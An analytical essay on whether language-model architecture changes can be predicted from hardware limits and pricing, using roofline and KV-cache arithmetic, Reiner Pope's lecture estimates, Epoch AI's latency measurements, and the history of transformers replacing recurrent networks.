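# Predicting AI architecture breakthroughs from engineering constraints and economics

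## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI model's architecture specifies which operations the model performs, in what order, and on what memory. It does not include the model's size, training data or training method. Most large language models use some version of the transformer architecture, and developers keep changing its parts. A change can make a model cheaper to run, let it work with longer texts, or fit a larger model within a training budget. Companies that order chips years ahead would like to know the next change in advance, as would anyone trying to judge how fast AI will progress.

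Some engineers and forecasters think that hardware limits and cost pressures narrow the choices in AI architecture so far that an informed outsider can predict the next step. *Reiner Pope – The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a blackboard lecture recorded in April 2026, opens with a version of this view. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel told viewers that once they understood how a cluster of chips trains and runs a model, they would see why architectures and prices look as they do, and "fundamentally why AI progress is the way it is". Pope, who gave the lecture, heads the chip startup MatX and earlier worked on Google's AI chips. Patel disclosed at the outset that he has invested in MatX, so neither man is a neutral source on how much hardware matters.

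Taken literally, Patel's promise was about understanding things that already exist. The stronger claim considered here is that an observer who knows the engineering and economic limits can identify the next change before it happens.

### What limits a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it predicts the next token from the preceding text. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts tokens well. Inference is running the trained model. Engineers measure the arithmetic in both phases in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

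Three things bound any computation, according to *How To Scale Your Model*'s chapter *All About Rooflines*: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it can move data, and how much data its memory holds. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units, in bytes per second. The roofline model estimates running time from arithmetic speed and bandwidth:

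running time = the larger of (FLOPs ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A chip computes and fetches data at the same time, so the slower activity determines the total time. If fetching takes ten milliseconds and arithmetic takes two, a design that halves the arithmetic saves no time.

Architectures differ in how much they strain each of these limits. A recurrent network, the usual design for language before the transformer, reads tokens one after another and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so its memory needs stay constant, but each step must wait for the one before. Attention, the central operation of the transformer, lets the model draw on earlier tokens directly. In full attention, the standard form, the model compares each token with every earlier one. It computes a key for each token, which it compares later tokens against, and a value, which holds the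 information those tokens can take from it. Recomputing all the keys and values at every step would be very wasteful, so the model stores them in a KV cache and rereads the cache for each new token.

The size of the cache follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Layers are the successive stages of the model. Key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains, and the factor of 2 counts one key and one value. The same book's chapter *All About Transformer Inference* works through LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta with 40 layers, 40 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. Each token therefore takes 819,200 bytes, or about 0.8 megabytes. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 gigabytes, and four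 such texts take up more memory than the model's parameters, which need 26 gigabytes. The example is unfavourable because Meta had not designed this model for long texts.

Memory bandwidth is also a constraint. While the model generates text, attention performs roughly one FLOP for each byte it reads from the cache. Google's TPU v5e, the chip in the book's example, can perform about 240 FLOPs in the time it takes to read a byte, so nearly all of its arithmetic capacity is idle during attention.

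Someone who had only these numbers could foresee pressure to shrink the cache. They could also see from the formula which quantities to cut, namely the number of heads, the head dimension, the bytes per number and the number of layers that keep their own cache. A designer could also keep fewer tokens. But the formula doesn't rank these options or show how much each would reduce quality. Builders need experiments to find that out, and they extend the results with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its parameters, data or compute.

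### The argument from shared limits

In its strongest form, the claim is that an observer can tell which limit model designers will face next and name the remedy in advance. The reasoning is that builders of large models buy similar chips at similar prices and have finite budgets. At any moment one limit is tighter than the others, and by the roofline arithmetic, relieving any other limit gains little. A builder who relieves the tightest limit can offer the same model for less, or a better one for the same money. Rivals then have to follow, so the remedy spreads. Pope remarks that labs have reason to price close to their costs because a competitor could otherwise undercut them. The limits also change slowly enough to be visible ahead of time. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, estimates that a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Pope adds that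 the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth has stayed fairly stable across several generations of Nvidia chips.

People who build these systems reason similarly. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind textbook that contains the two chapters above, advises model designers to anticipate bottlenecks and design around them. It considers a 20% gain on benchmarks irrelevant if the change lowers roofline efficiency by 20%. It also reports that promising architectures routinely fail because they run inefficiently at scale or because nobody does the work to make them efficient. Pope co-wrote the book, so it is not independent support for his lecture. Chip designers face the inverse problem of betting on what algorithms will look like when the chip arrives, often two or three years later. Google's TPU was a successful bet on matrix multiplication,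 but the book concedes that it could have been a costly mistake had neural networks changed fundamentally.

The most explicit written version of the claim is *What Actually Works*, an essay by the blogger lambpetros, which argues that fit with the hardware predicts adoption better than small-scale benchmark results do. It proposes that a technique typically takes about 12 months to go from publication to standard practice if it changes only the model's weights, 24 if it needs new low-level chip code, and 36 if it needs new serving systems. Lambpetros also accepts that it would count against the thesis if a technique clearly unsuited to graphics chips became standard in leading models. However, each delay rests mainly on one recent technique, and lambpetros judged which techniques suited the hardware while already knowing which ones had been adopted.

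The underlying idea is an old one in economics. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) described "focusing devices" that steer inventive effort towards particular problems. A commentary on the paper in the *Revista Brasileira de Inovação* summarises Rosenberg's position as saying that overcoming constraints is often the cause of technical change, while prices may be an effect. This is close to the architecture claim, but Rosenberg added that industrial societies solve only some of the problems they are capable of solving, and only from among those that people happen to formulate and actively pursue. A known bottleneck therefore gives inventors a reason to look for a solution, but doesn't determine whether they will look or what they will find. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* also pointed to the high failure rates of innovating firms. Firms fail for many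 reasons, but they generally know their own constraints well, and that knowledge has evidently not been enough to predict which innovations will succeed.

The argument also assumes that hardware is fixed, which the history of neural networks calls into question. Hooker coined "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of whether it is better than the alternatives. Researchers argued in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism, which the general-purpose processors of the time did not provide. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and film, later provided it, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores for an image-recognition task; a year later another team did the same task with two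 cores and four GPUs. A careful observer in 1995, reasoning correctly from the chips then in use, would probably have dismissed deep networks. Hooker's history thus supports the premise that hardware fit matters for adoption but undercuts the inference that outsiders can predict the winner. Algorithm research can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that do not yet exist, partly to create a market for those chips.

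Even on fixed hardware, a limit may leave several remedies open. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, went further than most towards calculating which one to choose. They assessed 1,942 candidate designs for the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, trained 170 of them, and fitted a scaling law that predicts a design's error from its proportions. They combined this law with a roofline estimate of speed to pick a design as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing small model. They then trained both on the same mixture of data, and their design had 19.42% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

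Constraints can therefore determine much of a model's design, at least on one device and at small scale. In this study, they determined the model's proportions, including its width and depth, the number of attention heads, and how many of its parallel sub-networks to use for each token. The researchers chose the list of components beforehand, but a forecaster of architecture usually wants to predict components that are not yet on the list. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to derive the constraints again for linear attention or a hybrid design. They also found no design that was best across devices and workloads, which weakens the premise that everyone faces the same limit.

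### Inference, explanation and forecast

People who reason from constraints do three different things, and success at one of them easily passes for success at another.

One use of this reasoning is to infer the design of systems that already exist. Pope, for instance, uses Google's published prices to estimate how much cache its Gemini model keeps per token. A correct inference is evidence that the equations describe real systems, but not that anyone could have used them to identify the design before its builders did.

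Another is retrodiction, which means using constraints to explain a past change after the outcome is known. Such accounts can be true and useful, but they are easy to produce because the writer knows which design won and can pick, from the several limits that applied at the time, the one it relieved. They tend to leave out rival designs that relieved the same limit but failed. People who know an outcome also tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was.

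Only a constraint-based forecast tests the claim directly, meaning one that derives a technical change from a hardware limit or a cost and was recorded before the change was known. Pope made one in the lecture. He saw no good way around the bandwidth needed to reread very long texts, and expected texts far longer than those then common to be prohibitively expensive to process. He gave no date, but he specified both a limit and a consequence, so later models could show the forecast to be wrong.

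Many statements about future architectures are harder to test. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would bet that there is a new architecture that would be as big an advance as transformers were over LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat by a former opponent. Altman's forecast gives a rough size of effect but no bottleneck, design or date, and it is hard to imagine an event that would refute it.

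How much a correct forecast proves also depends on who made it. The Independent reported Altman's prediction that the next big breakthrough would come when AI systems gain "infinite, perfect memory", along with his remark that OpenAI was working towards this in 2026. A forecast by someone building the technology is partly a plan. The builder has private knowledge and can spend money to make the forecast come true, so its success is weaker evidence that an outsider could have derived it from constraints. The same is partly true of the best-known forecast in computing, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would steadily double. Hooker recounts that Moore thought the prediction would sell more chips, and chipmakers later relied on it for predictable profits.

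### The five-point score

A forecast can be right about the problem and wrong about the solution, or right about both and ten years early. A single verdict of hit or miss would hide this. The five-point score therefore gives one point for each of the following:

- the bottleneck: the limit in the forecast was the one that drove the change;
- the direction: builders responded in the general way that the forecast described;
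- the design: they adopted the specific mechanism in the forecast;
- the date: they adopted it when the forecast said they would;
- the effect on capability: models became able to do what the forecast said they would, as distinct from becoming cheaper.

A partly correct answer earns half a point. A wrong answer earns nothing, and neither does silence.

For example, an engineer might write in 2028: "Moving data between chips will soon take longer than doing the arithmetic. Developers will have to send less data, and they will do it by having chips exchange results only at every tenth layer. All leading models will work this way by the end of 2031, and they will prove theorems that today's models cannot."

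| Point | Invented outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Traffic between chips does become the tightest limit | 1 |
| Direction | Builders send less data | 1 |
| Design | Chips still exchange results at every layer, in compressed form | 0 |
| Date | Half of the leading models send less data by the end of 2031, the rest by 2033 | ½ |
| Effect on capability | Models cost less to run and prove no new theorems | 0 |

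The engineer scores 2½ out of 5. The separate marks matter more than the total, because the forecast would have been fairly useful to a buyer of network equipment but no use to a mathematician. The points also differ in difficulty. Engineers often already know what the bottleneck is, and naming a design takes little foresight if someone has already published it and the only open question is whether it will spread. Each case below ends with its score. If the forecaster was also a builder, the score should be read with that in mind.

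## Reading present-day architectures from prices and hardware

Inferring the design of a model that already exists is the easiest test of reasoning from constraints. The model is known to work, and anyone can look up its price and time its answers. The observer does not have to predict future hardware or a date, so the five-point score does not apply. If observers cannot identify a design under these conditions, there is little reason to expect them to predict designs that nobody has built.

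The fullest worked example is Pope's blackboard lecture for Patel, in which Pope uses two equations and a few public numbers to estimate quantities that AI companies rarely publish.

### Two equations and a batch size

Providers do not run a large model for one user at a time. At each step, the chips take a batch of conversations from different users and generate one new token for each. Pope compares two times for such a step:

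computing time = batch size × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

reading time = (bytes of parameters + batch size × text length × cache bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

By the roofline model, a step takes at least as long as the longer of two times, the time to do the arithmetic and the time to read from memory. The arithmetic time depends on the chips' speed, measured in multiplications per second, and on the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks (the "experts"), so the active parameters are a small part of the total. The chips still have to read nearly all the parameters, because different tokens in the batch need different experts. Pope leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself, which he considers small.

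The chips read the parameters once per step, however many conversations are in the batch, so a larger batch divides the cost of that reading among more users. Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading the cache, because each conversation has its own. Pope says the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. This helps explain a pricing pattern Patel had asked about, in which several companies charge six times the price for a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. On Pope's account, the provider gets the extra speed from smaller batches, so each user pays for a larger share of the parameter reading. A slow mode would save little, because ordinary batches already divide that cost among many users.

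To find the best batch size, Pope sets the time for reading parameters equal to the computing time and ignores the cache for the moment:

total parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth = batch size × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

Solving for the batch size gives

batch size = (arithmetic speed × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

The first bracket depends only on the chip and the number format. Pope puts it at about 300 on most GPUs when each parameter takes half a byte. The balance point is therefore a batch of about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. If the batch is smaller, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. Increasing the batch beyond the balance point hardly lowers the cost per token.

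Pope tried the rule on a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He recalled that it activates 32 of its 256 experts and took the ratio as 8, which gives a batch of about 2,400. But the formula uses the ratio of total to active parameters. Earlier he had quoted about 700 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V3, which gives a ratio of about 19 and a batch of about 5,700. The expert count and the parameter counts cannot both be right for the same model, because if each token used one expert in eight, plus the parts of the model that every token passes through, at least an eighth of the parameters would be active, or about 88 billion, not 37 billion. Later in the lecture Pope was less sure of the number of active experts and put it at "maybe 32 experts or 16 experts".

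The slip doesn't affect the equations, but it makes the answer less than half of what the parameter counts imply. It also affects the next estimate. Pope estimated that a step takes about 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once, so a batch of 2,000 yields about 128,000 tokens per second. He said this was about a thousandth of the traffic he remembered Google announcing for Gemini, and Patel concluded that a company needs at least that share of Gemini's volume to be competitive. With a batch of 5,700, the threshold is nearly three times as high.

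Pope called the rule "remarkably accurate to practice", but added that operators usually double or triple the calculated batch. Doubling or tripling 2,400 gives 4,800 to 7,200, a range that includes 5,700. Rough agreement with practice therefore cannot show which ratio is correct.

### From a price step to a cache size

The cache estimate bears more directly on architecture. According to Patel, Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope explains that the computing time for each new token hardly changes with the length of the text, while the time for reading the cache grows in proportion to it. Computation therefore determines the cost for short texts, and cache reading determines it for long ones. A provider that wants to make a profit at every length would raise its price somewhere near the length at which the two times are equal.

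Pope assumed that the crossover lies at 200,000 tokens and that the batch is large enough to make parameter reading negligible. Setting the two remaining times equal gives

batch size × text length × cache bytes per token ÷ memory bandwidth = batch size × active parameters ÷ arithmetic speed

The batch size cancels. With 300 for the hardware ratio and a guess of 100 billion active parameters,

cache bytes per token = 100 billion ÷ (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,667

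If this estimate is even roughly right, Gemini could not be rereading a cache like that of LLaMA 2-13B, the older Meta model in the earlier example. That model needs 819,200 bytes per token, almost 500 times the estimate for Gemini.

The estimate does not identify Gemini's actual design, because Pope found two kinds that fit. One is full attention with a single cache that all the layers share for distant text, an approach he attributes to the chatbot company Character.AI and to Google's own Gemma models. With eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, this cache would take 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 bytes per token at one byte per number, which Pope accepted as a match. The second kind is sparse attention, in which the model keeps a larger cache but reads only part of it at each step. A model with 20 separate caches of that size would store 40,960 bytes per token, but it would read only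 about 1,667 on average if it consulted roughly one token in 25.

These two models read about the same amount of memory per step, which is the only quantity Pope's equation measures, but they would behave differently. For a text of 200,000 tokens, the shared cache occupies about 0.4 gigabytes and the 20 separate caches occupy about 8 in total. The sparse model also has to select which tokens to consult and may miss an important one. A price step could therefore at best limit the product of several design choices, without determining the individual choices.

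The number depends on assumptions that Pope mostly stated, and some of them conflict with other parts of the lecture. His figure of 300 already includes the half byte per parameter. The cache equation contains no parameter bytes, so the hardware ratio there should be 600, which halves the result. He also treated the time spent reading parameters as negligible after saying that operators run at two or three times the balance point. At twice the balance point, reading the parameters takes half as long as the computing, which leaves only half the compute time for reading the cache.

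| Assumption changed | Cache bytes read per token |
|---|---|
| None (Pope's calculation) | 1,667 |
| Hardware ratio of 600 | 833 |
| Batch at twice the balance point | 833 |
| Both of these | 417 |
| Crossover at 100,000 tokens | 3,333 |
| 400 billion active parameters | 6,667 |

The weakest assumption is that prices track costs. Competition may push them together, as Pope argues, but a provider may also use a price step to discourage long requests. *The million token models*, a newsletter article, interprets tiered prices as a way to steer developers towards shorter prompts. It also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at a flat $2 per million input tokens, which contradicts what Patel told Pope. Neither source is Google's own price list. If the article is right about the flat price, there is no price step from which to start the calculation.

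Such reasoning can easily produce more than one answer, as the prices for stored caches show. Some providers let customers pay to keep a cache for five minutes or an hour, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. Patel guessed that the five-minute caches stay in the chips' own high-bandwidth memory and the hour-long ones in ordinary computer memory, which Pope called "a pretty good assumption". Pope then worked out how long each type of memory takes to read in full, assuming that a provider matches this time to the storage period. High-bandwidth memory takes about 20 milliseconds, ordinary memory 1 to 10 seconds, flash storage about a minute and a spinning disk about an hour. From the same prices, he now concluded that providers use flash and spinning disks, though he was surprised that anyone still used disks for this.

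### How much data the models train on

Pope applies the same method to estimate the amount of training data, again using the guess of 100 billion active parameters. He assumes that a company spends its money best when pre-training, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) and inference each cost about the same. Pre-training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token, and inference takes 2. But he also assumes that inference uses the chips only about 30% as efficiently, so the cost per token is nearly equal. On these assumptions, a company should train a model on roughly as many tokens as the model will later process for users.

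Pope supposed that a leading model handles 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it. That is about 260 trillion tokens, which he rounded to 200 trillion. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives the best model for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running it, the optimum is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. On these figures, companies train their models on about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

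The inputs are uncertain. Pope began with 500 million tokens per second and divided by ten to allow for several models in one product family. The only outside check was a rumour of 150 trillion training tokens, which Patel conceded was not well sourced. Equal spending is, as Pope said, a rule of thumb. When one cost falls and another rises as power laws, their total is lowest when the ratio of the costs is the inverse of the ratio of their exponents, so the costs are equal only if the exponents match. Still, even a tenfold error would leave the models well above the Chinchilla amount, so that broad conclusion is much more reliable than the figure of 100.

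### Timing the models

Researchers can also infer a model's architecture from its response times, without relying on prices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this method in 2026 to compare two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It made the comparison because the two companies price long requests differently. OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by half on requests of more than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rates at any length up to its limit of 1 million. With the same guess of 100 billion active parameters, Pope's formula would give about 1,225 cache bytes per token for GPT-5.6 and at most 333 for Claude.

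Epoch AI measured the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. During this delay, the model has to process the entire prompt. Full attention makes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons for a prompt of n tokens, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Most of the remaining work grows in proportion to length. As prompts get longer, the delay should therefore curve upwards if a model relies heavily on full attention, and rise in nearly a straight line if it mostly avoids full attention.

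The prompts ranged from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and ended with an instruction to reply with the single word "OK". Epoch AI switched off the models' reasoning so that they would answer at once. Each prompt opened with the same passage of about 2,050 tokens, which the provider had already cached, followed by a 16-digit number that was new each time and prevented the provider from reusing anything after it. The researchers sent the requests one at a time, in blocks that contained every length in random order, so that a busy hour would not affect only the long prompts. They then fitted the curve

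delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The coefficient γ measures the curvature, so it should be close to zero for a model that makes little use of full attention.

| Model | Requests | γ (seconds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

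Queues and network traffic can delay a response but cannot make it faster than the model allows, so ordinary curve fitting might mistake a few slow responses for curvature. Epoch AI therefore used three estimators. The main one, a Student-t regression, gives less weight to unusually slow requests. The second, a stochastic-frontier regression, assumes that every request suffers some extra delay, and the third assumes that only some do. All three found similar curvature for the GPT models and little or none for Claude. (The intervals in the table come from a separate robust regression.)

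The contrast between the GPT models and Sonnet is convincing. Faster chips would shrink β and γ together, so their ratio is a fairer comparison than γ alone. The ratio is about 1.4 for Terra and 0.9 for Sol, but only about 0.1 for Sonnet even at the top of its interval. The evidence on Opus is much weaker. Its interval runs from well below zero to above Terra's value, so the data are compatible with either a straight line or a curve like GPT-5.6's. Epoch AI calls the Opus result inconclusive in its appendix but groups Opus with Sonnet in the main text.

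Pope simplified his calculation by leaving out the arithmetic of attention, which he expected to matter only at millions of tokens. In the fitted curve for Terra, the quadratic part overtakes the linear part at about 690,000 tokens. For a model of this kind, computing time per token rises with context length, so the crossover in Pope's cache calculation would move.

Epoch AI infers from the near-straight line that full attention contributes much less to Claude's handling of long prompts than to GPT's, but does not claim to know what replaces it. Makers of open models have reduced the quadratic part by mixing a few full-attention layers with linear ones, by using sparse attention, or by restricting some layers to a window of recent tokens. A straight line alone does not distinguish between these methods, so the measurement, like the price step, narrows the range of possible architectures without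 identifying the specific design.

The delay also includes parts of the provider's system that outsiders cannot see. Early runs on Claude did not use the shared opening passage, and their times varied widely. Adding the passage cut the typical deviation for Sonnet at 100,000 tokens from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that the provider sends requests with the same cached opening to the same servers, but could not confirm this.

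Later measurements suggest that the method can detect changes between versions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol showed about as much curvature as GPT-5.6 Sol, but in GPT-6.1 Sol, γ fell by 59%, from 11.7 to 4.8. GPT-6.1 Sol was slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds against 1.3) but faster at 850,000 (15.1 against 17.4). These figures imply that the linear coefficient rose from about 9.6 to 11.7, so faster hardware alone does not explain the change. Attention probably became more efficient. OpenAI may have changed the architecture, or only written faster code for the attention step.

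### From hardware to model size

Analysts can also estimate a model's size from hardware. One outside analyst estimated how much computing power Anthropic had for training, derived the model size that would make the best use of it, and checked whether the result would fit in the memory of the machines that serve customers. For Claude Mythos 5, this gave about 10 trillion parameters in total and 1.3 trillion active. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill about half of the 21 terabytes of memory in a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, leaving the rest for caches.

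The analyst then needed a cache size, and proposed a rule based on models with published designs:

cache bytes per token ≈ 0.2 × √(active parameters)

Published designs vary widely around this rule. The rule uses a factor of 0.2, but Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, corresponds to about 0.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to about 0.02. For 100 billion active parameters, the rule gives about 63,000 bytes per token, or 38 times Pope's estimate for Gemini. The Llama factor gives about 126,000 and the DeepSeek factor about 6,300. Companies may well have made different choices, and a sparse design stores more than it reads. But applying the rule to a model's size alone would give half the true cache size for Llama 3 405B and ten times the true size for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

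The analyst's cost estimates also weaken the assumption that prices track costs. They imply that Anthropic earns a gross margin of more than 80% on sales to developers, and that an output token costs about 16 times as much to produce as an input token, while Anthropic charges only five times as much. Patel had treated a fivefold price difference as a measure of how badly memory bandwidth limits text generation. If the analyst is even roughly right, the price difference greatly understates the cost difference.

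A change in price can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, then cut both prices by two thirds with Opus 4.5, which also generated text faster. One reader of the analysis concluded that the newer model must be much smaller. The analyst replied that its size could have stayed the same, because Anthropic was gaining access to better-suited racks during 2025. Gross margins are not enough to determine a model's size either. For the later Opus 4.8, a guess of 650 billion active parameters implies a margin of 83–84%, and 400 billion implies 87–89%, but public estimates of the real margin are too imprecise to show which guess is closer.

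The companies could settle such questions by disclosing more, but Epoch AI reports no confirmation from OpenAI or Anthropic of its inference, and Pope cited nothing from Google to support his cache estimate. One of his other conclusions agrees with a developer's own account. His equations favour spreading a model's experts across the chips of a single rack, with little or no division of layers between racks, and he told Patel that DeepSeek reports serving its models this way. However, Pope already knew of the report, and it describes how DeepSeek runs a model, not the model's architecture.

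Open models would allow a stricter check, because anyone can inspect their layers. A tester could run several on known hardware, time them as Epoch AI timed GPT and Claude, and ask analysts to identify each model's attention design from its timing curve without knowing which model it was. Epoch AI reports no test of this kind.

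## The transformer replaces recurrent networks, 2014 to 2018

The first of the eight cases is the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. In 2014 researchers began to build translation systems from two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. In the same year Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which let the decoder use individual source words instead of relying on one summary of the whole sentence. In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. They called the result the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. In 2018 OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT used the same architecture for language in general.

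The transformer replaced recurrent networks largely because it made better use of parallel chips. This is the usual explanation, but it was made in hindsight. Several teams knew in 2016 that recurrent networks used these chips inefficiently, and they designed different ways around the problem.

### Why recurrent networks left chips idle

Engineers call the summary that a recurrent network carries forward its hidden state, h. At step t the network computes

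h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

where x(t) represents the current token. The network can prepare all the x values at once, but it needs h(1) before it can compute h(2), and h(2) before h(3). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same problem affects the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each parameter contributed to the error. A 50-token sentence therefore takes 50 dependent steps forwards and 50 backwards in every layer, and extra arithmetic units do nothing to shorten the chain.

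A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, far more than one step of one sentence requires. The standard way to keep it busy was to process a batch of sentences side by side, and a large batch could remove most of an LSTM's speed disadvantage. *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016) compared the speed of a new, more parallel layer with that of an LSTM layer in Nvidia's optimised software. With 8 sequences of 512 tokens in a batch, the new layer was 16.9 times as fast. With 256 sequences, it was only 1.3 times as fast, because the large batch already gave the LSTM enough parallel work.

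Large batches need memory, however, and long sequences fill it quickly. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gave this as the reason the serial chain becomes critical for longer texts. The limit was therefore tighter for longer texts and for chips with less memory. A rich company could also get around it by using more chips. Google trained its main translation system of 2016, an LSTM design called GNMT, on 96 GPUs for six days.

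### The comparison in the 2017 paper

The transformer's central operation is self-attention, in which the tokens of a text consult one another. The model computes a query for each token, along with the key and value described earlier. It multiplies each query with every key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In matrix form,

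Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d_k) V

where softmax is the function that produces the weights and d_k is the length of a key. Every token can do this at the same moment because none needs another's result from the same layer.

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrent and convolutional layers. A convolutional layer combines each token with a few neighbours, k tokens in all. The text has n tokens, and each token is represented by d numbers, called the width. The right-hand columns apply the formulas to a sentence of 50 tokens, with a width of 512 and k = 3, ignoring constant factors.

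| Layer | Operations | Sequential steps | Operations in the example | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | 1.3 million | 1 |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | 13.1 million | 50 |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | 39.3 million | 1 |

The paper also compared path length, the number of steps a signal must travel between two distant tokens. Long paths make it harder for a network to learn that one word depends on another. In the example, the longest path is 50 steps in a recurrent layer and one in a self-attention layer. A stack of convolutions with widening gaps needs about four layers to connect the two ends of the sentence.

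Self-attention takes n ÷ d times as many operations as recurrence, where n is the text's length in tokens and d is the model's width, so it takes fewer only when the text is shorter than the width. Most sentences in translation were short enough. With a width of 512, the two take the same number of operations at 512 tokens, and self-attention takes ten times as many at 5,120. For long texts, Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of each token, which they planned to investigate later.

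The tenfold saving is misleading, though, because the formula counts only the interactions between tokens. A transformer layer also has to compute the queries, keys and values, combine the results, and pass each token through a feed-forward network. In the paper's base model, these parts add about 12 × n × d² multiplications, or 157 million for the example sentence. An LSTM layer of the same width has about 8 × d² parameters and uses each once per token, so it needs 105 million. A complete transformer layer therefore does roughly one and a half times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer. A forecaster who counted only operations would have wrongly picked the LSTM, because the transformer does its arithmetic in a few large matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU, while the LSTM spreads its own over 50 steps.

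The transformer can process positions in parallel only when it already has the text. During training it has the correct translation, so it can process every position at once, with a mask that keeps each position from using later words. When it generates a translation, it still produces one token at a time. The 2017 design removed a training bottleneck but left generation serial, which is why the KV cache and the memory bandwidth needed to read it became the next concern.

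### Rival remedies for the same bottleneck

In *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind came closest to deriving an architecture from stated requirements. They observed that recurrent networks are serial and so cannot process the positions in a text in parallel. They wanted a translation network whose running time grew in proportion to text length, whose operations preferably ran in parallel, whose representation of the source grew with the source, and whose signals travelled short paths. Their network, ByteNet, met all of these requirements by using convolutions whose inputs are spaced further apart in each layer. Because the spacing doubles from layer to layer, relatively few layers cover a long stretch of text.

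The transformer meets three of the four requirements. The exception is running time proportional to sequence length, since full attention takes quadratic time. Kalchbrenner and colleagues counted quadratic running time against the existing recurrent networks with attention. Their objection was reasonable because they translated character by character, which makes sequences several times longer. But anyone applying their list strictly in 2016 would have rejected the transformer's design.

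Other teams kept part of the older designs. At Salesforce, Bradbury and colleagues moved the heavy matrix multiplications out of the recurrence and into convolutions, which run in parallel. The remaining recurrence only mixed the old state with new values, element by element, and took very little time. When classifying film reviews, their quasi-recurrent network took 150 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 480 for an LSTM, and was slightly more accurate (91.4% against 90.9%).

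Facebook's researchers replaced recurrent networks with convolutions in two stages. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and Grangier, 2016) replaced the network that reads the source sentence. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) also replaced the network that writes the translation, a month before the transformer appeared. The resulting system, ConvS2S, used attention in every layer of the decoder, but only to draw on the source sentence, and still used convolutions to relate the words within a sentence. The researchers found that five attention modules slowed training by just 4% compared with one and gave better translations. They concluded that attention was not the bottleneck in translation even though its computation is quadratic, which was good evidence that using more attention was practical.

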